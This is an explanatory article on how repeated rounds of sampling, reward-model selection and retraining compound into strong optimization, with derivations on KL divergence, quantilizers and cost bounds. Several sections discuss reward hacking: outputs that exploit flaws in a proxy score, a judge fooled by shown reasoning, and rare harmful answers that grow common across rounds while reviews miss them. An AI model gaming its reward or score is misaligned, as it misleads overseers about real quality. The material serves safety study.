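# How repeated selection and retraining add up to strong optimization

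## Sampling, selecting and retraining in rounds

Developers of large language models often improve a model by training it on the best of its own output. They sample several answers from the model, score them, keep the high-scoring ones, retrain the model on those, and repeat the process with the retrained model. One such cycle is a *round*, and the model before the first round is the *base model*. The method is appealing partly because it saves human work. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that people find it much easier to pick the best answer from a group than to write a good one. Once a program can do the picking, the loop needs very little human work.

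### One round, step by step

A model generates four answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". The first is correct but stiff, the second is friendly but wrong (the sky is blue because it reflects the sea), the third is clear and correct, and the fourth breaks off halfway. A separate program, the *reward model*, scores them 0.9, 1.4, 2.1 and −0.8. The developers keep the third answer and discard the others. They repeat this for several thousand prompts, then train the model on the selected answers exactly as they would on answers written by people. The retrained model produces clear and correct explanations somewhat more often. In the second round, it generates four new answers to each prompt, and the developers again keep the one with the highest score.

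The model can give four different answers to one prompt because a language model is a probability distribution over outputs. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Retraining on the selected answers raises their probability and lowers the total probability of the others, since all the probabilities must sum to one. Each round therefore changes the distribution, and the next round samples from the new one.

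### The score and what it stands for

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the model is trained to give scores that predict these choices. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 percent. In the example above, the clear answer scores 0.7 points more than the friendly, wrong one, which gives about 67 percent. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. *Helios* (2025), which presents a language model for the energy industry, trained its reward model this way, ranked candidate answers with it and fine-tuned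 on the top few.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another design, in which a model that handles both images and text reads two answers together and outputs a token naming the better one. ByteDance's researchers ran every pair in both orders, because such models can favour an answer for its position. They found this design more robust than the usual scoring.

Whatever its design, a reward model is a *proxy* for the *gold reward*, the trusted measure of quality, which may be careful human judgement or, for a sum or a computer program, an exact checker. The two differ because the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, some of them careless, and can favour any feature that happened to correlate with winning. Length is a well-known example. In *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report*, the Keye Team at Kuaishou (2025) reports that its reward model favoured longer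 answers, so the team had to add training pairs in which the shorter answer was better.

Human judgement is too slow and expensive to measure the gap at scale, so researchers often simulate it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) used a program that rates how positive a film review sounds as the gold reward. The experimenters had a language model write pairs of reviews, labelled each pair using the program's ratings plus random noise to imitate a human labeller, and trained a reward model on 10,000 of the labelled pairs. They could then compare this proxy with the gold reward on as many outputs as they liked.

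Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, found this gap with real judges. They studied voice assistants that reason while the user is still talking, and asked a language model to grade the conversations. All seven versions of their assistant got higher grades with this reasoning than without it, by up to 8.4 percent. A judge from a different model family gave all seven lower grades with the reasoning. When Li and Shi hid the reasoning from the original judge, most of the advantage disappeared for six of the seven. They also checked the assistants against 688 yes-or-no requirements, fixed before the assistants produced any output. Every assistant trained on judge-approved data or judge scores met fewer of these requirements when it reasoned. The judge was a general model following a grading rubric and had not been fitted to human comparisons, but it served the same role in the loop as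 a reward model. Training against such a score can raise it while the gold reward stalls or falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of how much a round changes a model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the old and new distributions. It is calculated from the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely an output is under the new model than under the old one.

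Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B, and the old model produces each half of the time. After a round the new model produces A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the new model produces each output:

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

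A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the old and new models changes it, here to 0.223. It also grows slowly compared with the change it measures. A new model that always produced A would be ln 2 = 0.693 nats from the old one. If A had started with a chance of one in a thousand, the result would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Real language models have too many possible answers to list, so developers sample from the new model and average the logarithm of the ratio over the sample. The result measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, but not whether it has become better or worse.

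### A family of methods

The simplest relative of the loop is *best-of-n* sampling at run time, which involves no training. The software generates n answers to a user's question and returns the one with the highest score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with the training version in a few lines of code. One function draws 16 candidates and returns the winner. The other saves the winner if it clears a quality threshold, fine-tunes the model on all the saved winners and repeats the process with the updated model. Run-time sampling has to generate n answers for every question, and the effects of selection can't build up because the model doesn't change.

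In the training version, *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, developers run ordinary supervised training on sampled outputs that passed a filter or won a best-of-n draw. They can do this once or in rounds. *Best-of-n distillation* refers more to a goal than to a method. The goal is to train a model so that one ordinary sample from it looks like the winner of a best-of-n draw, and the most direct way is to fine-tune on many winners. *Expert iteration* is broader. A search or selection procedure improves on the model's own choices, the model learns to imitate the improved choices, and the procedure then starts again from the better model. The board-game programs that made the idea famous used search.

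All of these methods discard the losing answers. *Iterated preference optimization* uses them: in each round, developers pair a better answer with a worse one and train the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes both kinds of update in the same setting. In its rejection-sampling version, each round samples outputs from the latest model, uses that same model to score them, and fits the next model to those above a threshold. The scorer therefore changes from round to round.

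In continuous reinforcement learning, each round is a single small update. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored above their group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. The updated model then generates the next batch.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested how much it matters how often the samples come from a fresh model, using counting puzzles with whole-number answers that a program can check exactly. The base model, with four billion parameters, solved 67.3 percent of the test problems. Fine-tuning on correct answers from one large draw left it at 66.9 percent. Splitting the same number of samples, 14,016, over three rounds, each drawn from the latest model, raised it to 70.1 percent. The three-round run differed from the single draw mainly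 in where the samples came from, but its gain over the single draw is small, and the uncertainty interval (0.2 to 6.2 points) nearly includes zero. GRPO, which refreshed its samples 300 times, reached 77.8 percent. Refreshing doesn't explain all of GRPO's lead, because GRPO also learns from wrong answers and drew more samples in this experiment.

### How the loop came into use

Rejection sampling goes back to John von Neumann, who in 1951 described how to draw samples from one distribution and discard some so that the rest follow another. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) credits Zelikman and colleagues with first showing, in 2022, that the loop of sampling, selecting and retraining improves reasoning in language models. In their method, STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the developers fine-tune it on the reasoning that reached the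 correct answer.

In 2023 several groups replaced the known answer with a learned reward model, including Dong and colleagues with RAFT and Gulcehre and colleagues with ReST. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats these and Meta's Llama 2 as variants of one method. The reason it gives for working in rounds is that sampling from the latest model was far more sample-efficient than returning to the starting model each time.

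*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used the method in a major public release. Meta's researchers improved the chat model through several successive versions, using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth. After that, they applied PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to each rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidates, and later rounds also reused top-scoring answers from all the earlier ones. The researchers considered rejection sampling broader because it tries many answers per prompt, and PPO deeper because each of its samples comes from a model that the previous step has just updated. They added that working in rounds makes this difference less pronounced.

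Yang and colleagues have since described the loop as a general algorithm in which each sample survives with a probability equal to its score. In their theory, they also measure the model's performance by that score. This makes the mathematics tractable but does not address what happens when the score is only a proxy for performance.

### Rounds in current training

The ByteDance team had run four rounds by the time it published Seed1.5-VL in 2025. In each round, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, gave the trained model a new batch of hard prompts, and kept the answers that the automatic checkers from the reinforcement learning stage marked correct. These answers went into the supervised training data for the next version. The team also wrote filters by hand to catch endless repetition and "overthinking", which evidently occurred even in answers marked correct.

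Kuaishou's Keye-VL 1.5, from the same year, used rejection sampling twice and relied more on a learned reward model. If the reward model scored a sampled answer above the existing reference answer, the sample replaced the reference. Fine-tuning on the updated data raised the average score across general benchmarks from 75.3 to 76.3.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of expert iteration to teach a model to turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, which state precisely what a correct program must do. They kept an output only if it compiled in Lean, a proof assistant, passed its tests and satisfied several language-model judges. Experts later reviewed 100 accepted outputs from the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, and found only 90 correct.

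In each round, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on everything collected so far. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026) also restart supervised training from a fixed checkpoint in each of an unstated number of iterations, and say that this avoids inheriting drift from the previous model. Restarting discards the old parameters, but the effects of accumulated selection can persist through the training data. If the training answers come from the latest model, the restarted model learns to imitate that model's distribution and ends up behaving much like it. In Qwen-CUA, the new model depends less on the previous one, because stronger teacher models and people supply much of the new material.

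Each round of selection in these pipelines looks mild. Picking the best of four answers discards three quarters of the samples, and a correctness check on problems that the model already solves half the time discards only half. But each round can start from the model trained in the previous one, so an answer that was rare in the base model may be common by the fourth round. Four rounds of best-of-four could have little more effect than one round, or they could have something like the effect of a single best-of-256 selection (4^4 = 256).

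## How strongly one round selects

The combined effect of four rounds of best-of-four depends on the effect of each round. There are three useful ways to measure one round's effect, and a round can be mild by one measure and extreme by another. The *largest density ratio* is the biggest factor by which a round raises the probability of any single output. It is useful for worst cases, such as working out how often the new model could at most write something terrible that the base model writes once in a million answers. The *KL divergence* is an average over the new model's outputs, so it describes the change in typical answers. The *expected gain* is the rise in the average score, usually measured in standard deviations of the base model's scores.

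### The winners of a best-of-n draw

If retraining works perfectly, the new model's outputs have the same distribution as the winners, which can be calculated exactly. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that each output is very unlikely, so that the scores are in effect continuous. Each output then has a *quantile* u, the probability that a fresh sample from the base model scores no higher. The median answer has u = 0.5, and an answer that beats 99 percent of the base model's samples has u = 0.99. Among samples from the base model, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

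The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n × u^(n−1). The density before selection was 1 everywhere, so this is also the density ratio:

new probability = base probability × n × u^(n−1).

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive this as the continuous case of a more general formula in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper that presents a method of best-of-n distillation. For best-of-four, the ratio is 4 for the very best output, 1 at quantile 0.63, 0.5 for the median output and 0.004 at the tenth percentile. The ratio never exceeds n, because an output can only win if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in one draw.

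The KL divergence follows by averaging the logarithm of the ratio, ln n + (n−1) ln u, over the winners. Among winners the average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats.

Best-of-n mostly removes bad answers. With four draws, the share of answers from the bottom half of the base model's range falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent, while the share from the top 1 percent rises only to 3.9 percent. Sessa and colleagues explain this by showing that best-of-n produces the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a reward of ln u, which is nearly flat for good outputs and falls steeply for bad ones. They conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to a flawed reward model, but warn that too large an n will still cause overoptimization.

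The density ratio and the KL divergence depend only on how the reward model ranks the outputs. The expected gain also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51. The *win rate* is the probability that the winner of n draws beats one fresh sample from the base model, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. It equals n/(n+1), or 80 percent for n = 4, because the fresh sample has one chance in n+1 of being the best of them all.

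### When the same output comes up twice

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, a formula researchers had commonly used as the exact value. The formula is accurate when the n draws are all different. If an output comes up twice, the second copy adds no new option, so the selection is weaker than it would be with n different outputs.

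Their simplest example has two outputs, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-four returns the better output unless all four draws are the worse one, so the better output's probability rises to 15/16. The KL divergence is 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. The error grows with more draws. Because the better output's probability can't exceed 1, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55 nats for best-of-256. The same calculation applies to a correctness check on a problem that the model solves half the time.

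The general formula of Sessa and colleagues covers such cases by replacing the factor n with a correction between 1 and n that shrinks as repeats become more likely. In the two-output example, the correction for the better output is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9375 (15/16). The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, with or without repeats.

How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no output has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-four and a δ of 0.001, that limit is 0.024 nats, and most long answers have probabilities far below 0.001. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When they asked Google's Gemma 9B model for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high even at about 20 draws. They propose estimating the divergence from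 the probability that the base model assigned to the winning output. They also point out that earlier plots of win rate or score against KL used the formula, so the plots never overstated how well best-of-n performed and sometimes understated it.

A related error can arise with soft best-of-N, which chooses among N candidates at random but favours those with high scores. Its distribution approaches a fixed target as N grows, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the simple bound of ln N can exceed the target's divergence by an arbitrarily large amount.

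### Quantilizers and their cost bound

A cap on the density ratio also limits harm, even harm that nobody has thought to define. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked this out in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, which considers an agent whose goal leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

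Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to their trusted probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer. In a training loop, outputs replace actions and the reward model's score replaces utility.

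The guarantee concerns any cost c that is never negative. An output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output gets probability zero. No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so no output contributes more than 1/q times as much to the expected cost as it did under the trusted distribution. Adding up the contributions gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

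A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of its trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The proof does not depend on the form of the cost function c, so the bound holds even for costs that the designers did not foresee and could not have measured.

The converse also holds, because if a method made one output more than 1/q times as likely, a cost that fell on that output alone would break the bound. So guaranteeing the bound for every possible cost means capping the density ratio at 1/q. The best way to raise the score under this cap is to give the highest-scoring outputs the full factor until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, describes the choice of cap as a trade-off between the score and the guaranteed limit on cost, with imitation giving the tightest limit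 and a pure maximizer giving none.

Best-of-n has the same protection with n in place of 1/q, because its density ratio never exceeds n, but it raises the score less than that cap would allow.

### What the bound depends on

The bound is relative, so its usefulness depends on how safe the starting distribution is. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) requires a trusted distribution that can be sampled many times without ever producing a bad output. Jermyn considers using a language model trained on human writing and prompted for the plan of a good person. Such a model may occasionally produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good, and stronger selection for impressive plans could make these plans more common. One commenter thought an unsafe starting distribution was a more serious problem than the factor 1/q.

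Rare harms are also hard to detect in a distribution. If developers read 3,000 outputs and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand (the usual 95 percent confidence limit), and best-of-four could raise it to four in a thousand. Another commenter on Jermyn's post objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the theorem only needs the expected cost under the trusted distribution to be finite. But if an extremely rare output can have an extremely high cost, most of the expected cost may come from outputs that no sample has contained. The bound is a multiple of the expected cost, so it would then be unknown too.

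The bound also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose actions drawn from the trusted distribution do great harm and great good about equally often, so the average is near zero. The bound then applies only to the harm, which is large, and selection may keep the harm while losing the good that offset it. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified, saying that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

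Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the bound covers one choice at a time. If a quantilizer with q = 1/4 makes ten choices and the total cost is the sum of ten separate costs, the expected total is still at most four times the expected total under the trusted distribution. But some harms occur only when several choices combine. Suppose an assistant writes ten parts of a program, and each part has a harmless-looking variant with a trusted probability of 0.1. The program does damage only if all ten variants occur together. Under independent sampling from the trusted distribution, the chance of this is one in ten billion. If the variants score well, the quantilizer makes each four times as likely, and the chance of all ten becomes 0.4^10, about one in ten thousand. The density ratio for the whole program is 4^10, or just over a million. Choosing among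 complete programs with q = 1/4 would reduce the factor to 4, but the assistant would then have to generate and rank complete programs.

### Best-of-four and a quantilizer compared

Every output a quantilizer can return has the same density ratio, 1/q, so its KL divergence, the average logarithm of that ratio, is ln(1/q). For q = 1/4 that is 1.39 nats, more than twice the KL divergence of best-of-four, although the largest density ratio is 4 for both.

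Beirami and colleagues analyse a practical version, which they call rewind-and-repeat. It keeps sampling until an output reaches a score threshold. If a fraction q of the base model's outputs reach the threshold, the result is a quantilizer that takes 1/q draws on average. With q = 1/4, it takes an average of four draws per answer, the same number as best-of-four. Rewind-and-repeat then wins against the base model 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for best-of-four.

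The ranking reverses when the methods are compared at equal KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.53 has the same divergence as best-of-four but wins only about 74 percent of the time. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n gave the better win rate for a given divergence, and that this rate was close to the best possible.

The highest average score under a KL limit comes from multiplying each output's base probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of selection, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. This distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the base scores are normally distributed with unit variance, the mean score rises by β standard deviations and the KL divergence from the base distribution is β²/2 nats.

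| Method, with normally distributed scores | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four | 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Best possible gain for 0.64 nats | no limit | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Best-of-four gets most of the gain available for its KL divergence, and its density ratio never exceeds 4. The method in the last row gains slightly more, but its density ratio grows without limit as the score rises, so a cost bound like Taylor's doesn't apply to it.

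Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-n exactly matches this KL-limited optimum. For a single output with no tied scores, they match only if the score is a multiple of ln u plus a constant. Normally distributed scores don't have this form, which explains the gap between 1.03 and 1.13. They also proved that the two methods become close, per token, for very long outputs whose score is a sum of local scores. That result requires n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token output would need about 22,000 draws, so the result gives little reason to treat best-of-four as equivalent to reinforcement learning.

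### A rare, harmful output with the top score

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores this answer above all others. One round of best-of-four raises the answer's probability to almost exactly four in a million, and a quantilizer with q = 1/4 does the same. Over ten million such prompts, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 40.

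The largest density ratio captures this increase in the harmful answer's frequency. The KL divergence hardly reflects it, because the harmful answer contributes only about 0.000006 of the 0.64 nats. The expected gain is misleading, because the average score rises slightly when harmful answers with high scores become more frequent.

A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that rare outputs have stayed rare. A training method could make the harmful answer more likely and scale down all the others by the same factor. For the same 0.64 nats, it could produce the harmful answer 6.3 percent of the time, with a density ratio of about 63,000. This is one reason equal KL divergences can mislead researchers who are comparing training methods.

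Best-of-n can make a rare output likely only when n is large. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, in which the best has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the KL divergence soon levels off, at about 1.4 nats by n = 100, because the draws almost always include the best of the four common outputs. It climbs again only when n nears 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear regularly among the candidates. A developer who saw the divergence level off might conclude that further selection was harmless.

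Best-of-n would need about a million draws per prompt to return the one-in-a-million answer 63 percent of the time. Jermyn doubted that quantilizing was competitive for a similar reason, since the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/q while the strength of selection grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Retraining between rounds may remove that obstacle, because selection can multiply from one round to the next. Ten rounds of best-of-four take only 40 draws per prompt but can make the best answers up to 4^10 times as likely, which is just over a million.

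## How rounds of selection multiply

If each retrained model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the winners it was trained on, ten rounds of best-of-four have the same effect as one best-of-1,048,576 draw from the base model.

Pick any score, and let F be the probability that one sample from the base model scores no higher. As in the one-round calculation, the probability for the best of n samples is F^n, and exact retraining makes this the probability for a single sample from the new model. In the second round, developers draw n samples from this new model, and the best of them scores no higher than the chosen score with probability (F^n)^n = F^(n²). Each further round raises the result to the power n again, so after k rounds it is F^(n^k). A single best-of-N draw from the base model gives F^N. The two agree at every score when

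N = n^k.

If no two outputs have the same score, distributions that agree at every score also agree on every output. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n returns a given output with probability F^n at its score minus F^n at the next lower score. The identity therefore stays exact even when the same output appears twice in a draw, unlike the usual formula for the KL divergence. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to analyze repeated best-of-n.

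A comparison with a knockout tournament shows why retraining reduces the number of samples needed. To find the best of 4^10 samples from the base model, a program could sort them into groups of four, send each group's winner to the next stage, and continue for ten stages, but it would have to generate all 1,048,576 samples. With retraining, a sample from the model after nine rounds is already as good, on average, as the winner of nine stages, so the last stage needs only four new samples. Each earlier stage also needs only four, for a total of 40 per prompt.

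Repeated selection needs fewer samples only if each round samples from the latest model. Forty samples from the base model would give just a best-of-40 selection. Rounds of different sizes also multiply, so best-of-4 followed by best-of-8 equals best-of-32.

A filter with a fixed pass mark selects only once if retraining is exact. If developers keep every answer that scores above 2, an exactly retrained model would produce only such answers, and a second round with the same mark would discard nothing. Best-of-n keeps selecting because it compares the latest model's answers with one another, so the standard rises as the model changes. A pass mark would have the same effect only if developers kept raising it.

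### Small draws and a moving anchor

Sessa and colleagues stated the identity in their paper on BOND and used it to build a training method, *iterative BOND*. They wanted the effect of a large N without drawing N samples for each prompt or choosing N in advance. A large N also magnifies errors in estimating an answer's quantile from a limited number of samples, because the answer's weight in the best-of-N distribution depends on that quantile raised to the power N−1. Mistaking a quantile of 0.99 for 0.98 lowers the weight by 3 percent when N is 4, but by a factor of about 32,000 when N is 1,024.

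Iterative BOND keeps n small and trains the current model towards the best-of-n distribution of an *anchor* model, which starts as the base model. After a set number of steps, a copy of the current model becomes the new anchor.

The training signal combines ordinary fine-tuning on the anchor's winning answers with reinforcement learning that rewards the current model's answers for ranking high among the anchor's. Sessa and colleagues use both because fine-tuning alone can spread probability over too many answers, while reinforcement learning alone can concentrate it on too few.

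The method was tested on writing summaries, with the anchor replaced every 1,000 steps. The score rose throughout training with n set to 2 or 4, and it rose faster with 4. Runs that aimed directly at best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off, starting with best-of-4. At the same KL divergence from the base model, the iterative and direct runs reached about the same quantiles. This fits the identity, which implies that the same total amount of selection has the same effect whether it is applied in one step or several. The quantiles came from the reward model, so the comparison doesn't test whether the summaries were actually better.

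J-BOND, a version that needs less compute, uses n = 2 and moves the anchor a little at every step. In the main runs, each step moved the anchor 2 percent of the way towards the current model's parameters, about as fast as replacing it every 50 steps. On a Gemma model with seven billion parameters, the gradual anchor raised the score as much as periodic replacement did, with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. The divergence grew linearly during training, as it would under repeated best-of-n, where each round adds about ln n nats. Google used J-BOND to train several models it released openly, including Gemma 1.1.

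There is less evidence on quality. Yang, Mei and colleagues ran a variant of J-BOND for three iterations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4 on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.86 after the first iteration to 7.78 after the third. With the same prompts and preference model, their own method's score rose from 7.99 to 8.20. The drop is small, and the other method's improvement suggests that the number of rounds alone did not cause it.

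### Score, cost and distance over ten rounds

The table applies the identity to best-of-four. The cost bound equals the equivalent n, as it does for any best-of-n draw.

| Rounds of best-of-four | Equivalent n, and cost bound | Samples per prompt | KL from the base model (nats) | Sum of the single-round KLs (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
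| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.93 | 3.18 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 32 | 10.09 | 5.09 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 12.86 | 6.36 | 4.9 |

The last column again assumes normally distributed scores. It approximates the expected maximum of n normal draws as (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4, a formula for n up to 100 million from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

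The gain grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, while the cost bound grows exponentially. For very large n, the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln n), which is about 1.67 √k when n = 4^k. (After ten rounds this formula gives 5.3, somewhat more than the 4.9 in the table.) The first round adds a full standard deviation to the average score and the tenth adds only about 0.28, but each multiplies the cost bound by four. Going from five rounds to ten raises the average score by about 1.6 standard deviations and multiplies the bound by 1,024.

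A bound that allows a millionfold increase in the rate of disaster is of little use unless the base model is extraordinarily safe. If the base model causes a disaster once in a million answers, the bound after ten rounds is a probability of 1.05 per answer, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The actual rate may be far lower, since the bound describes the worst case, in which the reward model ranks the disastrous answer first.

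### Why the steps add up to less than the total

A team that compares each new model only with its predecessor would measure 0.64 nats after every round, so no single measurement would show the change accumulating. Even adding up all ten measurements would give only 6.4 nats, about half the model's actual distance of 12.9 nats from the base model.

The two calculations differ because they average over different outputs. For any one output, the density ratios of the ten rounds multiply, so their logarithms add up exactly. But the KL divergence of the first round is an average over that round's winners, many of which were only moderately good and disappeared later. The total is an average over the final model's outputs. These ranked near the top in the early rounds, so each of those rounds nearly always multiplied their density by the full factor of four, which adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Averaged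 over the final outputs, the tenth round contributes 0.64 nats, the ninth 1.20, the eighth 1.34, and the earlier ones almost 1.39 each, for a total of 12.9.

Quantilizers don't have this discrepancy. The top quarter of the top quarter is the top sixteenth, so k rounds with fraction q equal one round with fraction q^k. Under the precise definition in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, only an output exactly on the threshold can receive less than the full factor of 1/q. Every other output that survives ten rounds receives the full factor in each. With q = 1/4, each round adds 1.39 nats, and the total is exactly the sum of the ten rounds, 13.9 nats.

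With other selection rules, the sum of the per-round distances can understate the total distance from the base model by much more. Suppose each round uses the rule that gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence, which multiplies the probability of an output with score r by e^(βr) before rescaling. After k rounds, the factor is e^(kβr). If the base model's scores are normally distributed with unit variance, each round moves the model β²/2 nats from the previous round, but the total distance from the base model is k²β²/2 nats. At 0.64 nats per round, the distances for ten rounds sum to 6.4 nats, but the model would be about 64 nats from the base model and its average score would have risen by 11.3 standard deviations. Real scores are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out, so the exact figures matter less than the growth with the square of k.

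Softer selection can compound in a similar way. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) considers loops in which the higher-scoring output is more likely, but not certain, to win, as when people choose between candidates. It cites 2024 work by Ferbach and colleagues showing that repeated selection with a single reward function shifts probability exponentially towards the highest-scoring outputs.

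Developers who keep a copy of the base model can easily estimate the total divergence directly from samples. This estimate is also more reliable than the formula behind the table, which overstates the divergence when outputs repeat. For n = 4^10, the formula is guaranteed to be accurate only if the most likely output has a probability far below one in a trillion. A 100-token answer with an average probability of 0.5 per token easily meets this condition, but a short factual answer does not.

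### The one-in-a-million answer

Suppose again that the base model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt one time in a million, and that the reward model mistakenly ranks this answer first. After k rounds of best-of-four, its probability is the chance that it appears at least once among 4^k samples from the base model:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^(4^k).

One round raises it to four in a million. It reaches 0.1 percent after five rounds, 6 percent after eight, 23 percent after nine, 65 percent after ten and over 98 percent after eleven.

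For most of this time, the growth is hard to see. Reviewers who read 100 answers to such prompts after the fifth round would miss the harmful one about nine times in ten. After the eighth round, they would almost certainly find it. A clean review at the halfway point is therefore weak evidence about the final model, even though the method and the reward model stay the same throughout.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. An exploit here is an output that scores high by using a flaw in the score. Rarity protects less against exploits when the model is retrained between rounds, because the number of rounds needed to make an exploit common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Five more rounds of best-of-four, which add 20 samples per prompt,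 make up for an exploit being a thousand times rarer. An answer with a base probability of one in a trillion would become the usual one after about 20 rounds.

The same arithmetic makes the loop attractive when the top-ranked answer is an unusually good proof or explanation, because ten rounds can turn a one-in-a-million success into the model's normal behaviour.

### The premises of the compounding argument

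The example relies on exact retraining and an unchanging mistake in the score. The general argument that mild rounds can add up to harmful optimization has four premises:

1. Each round makes higher-scoring outputs more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.
2. The retrained model reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs.
3. Later rounds use scores that contain the same errors.
4. The model can reach outputs that score at the top but are bad by the gold reward.

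If all four hold, the bad outputs at the top of the ranking multiply until they are common. This can happen even if no one selects strongly in any one round and the model has no goal of its own.

The preference for high scores is built into best-of-n. The other premises are empirical, and a loop can fail to satisfy them.

Real retraining learns from a finite set of winners and can miss or distort parts of their distribution. If developers draw four samples for each of 5,000 prompts, the one-in-a-million answer has only a 2 percent chance of appearing in the first round. If it doesn't appear, the training data doesn't directly raise its probability, which then depends on how the model generalizes from the answers it did see. Weaker retraining mainly causes delay. If each round doubled the answer's probability instead of quadrupling it, ten rounds would multiply it by 1,024, and a millionfold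 increase would take 20 rounds.

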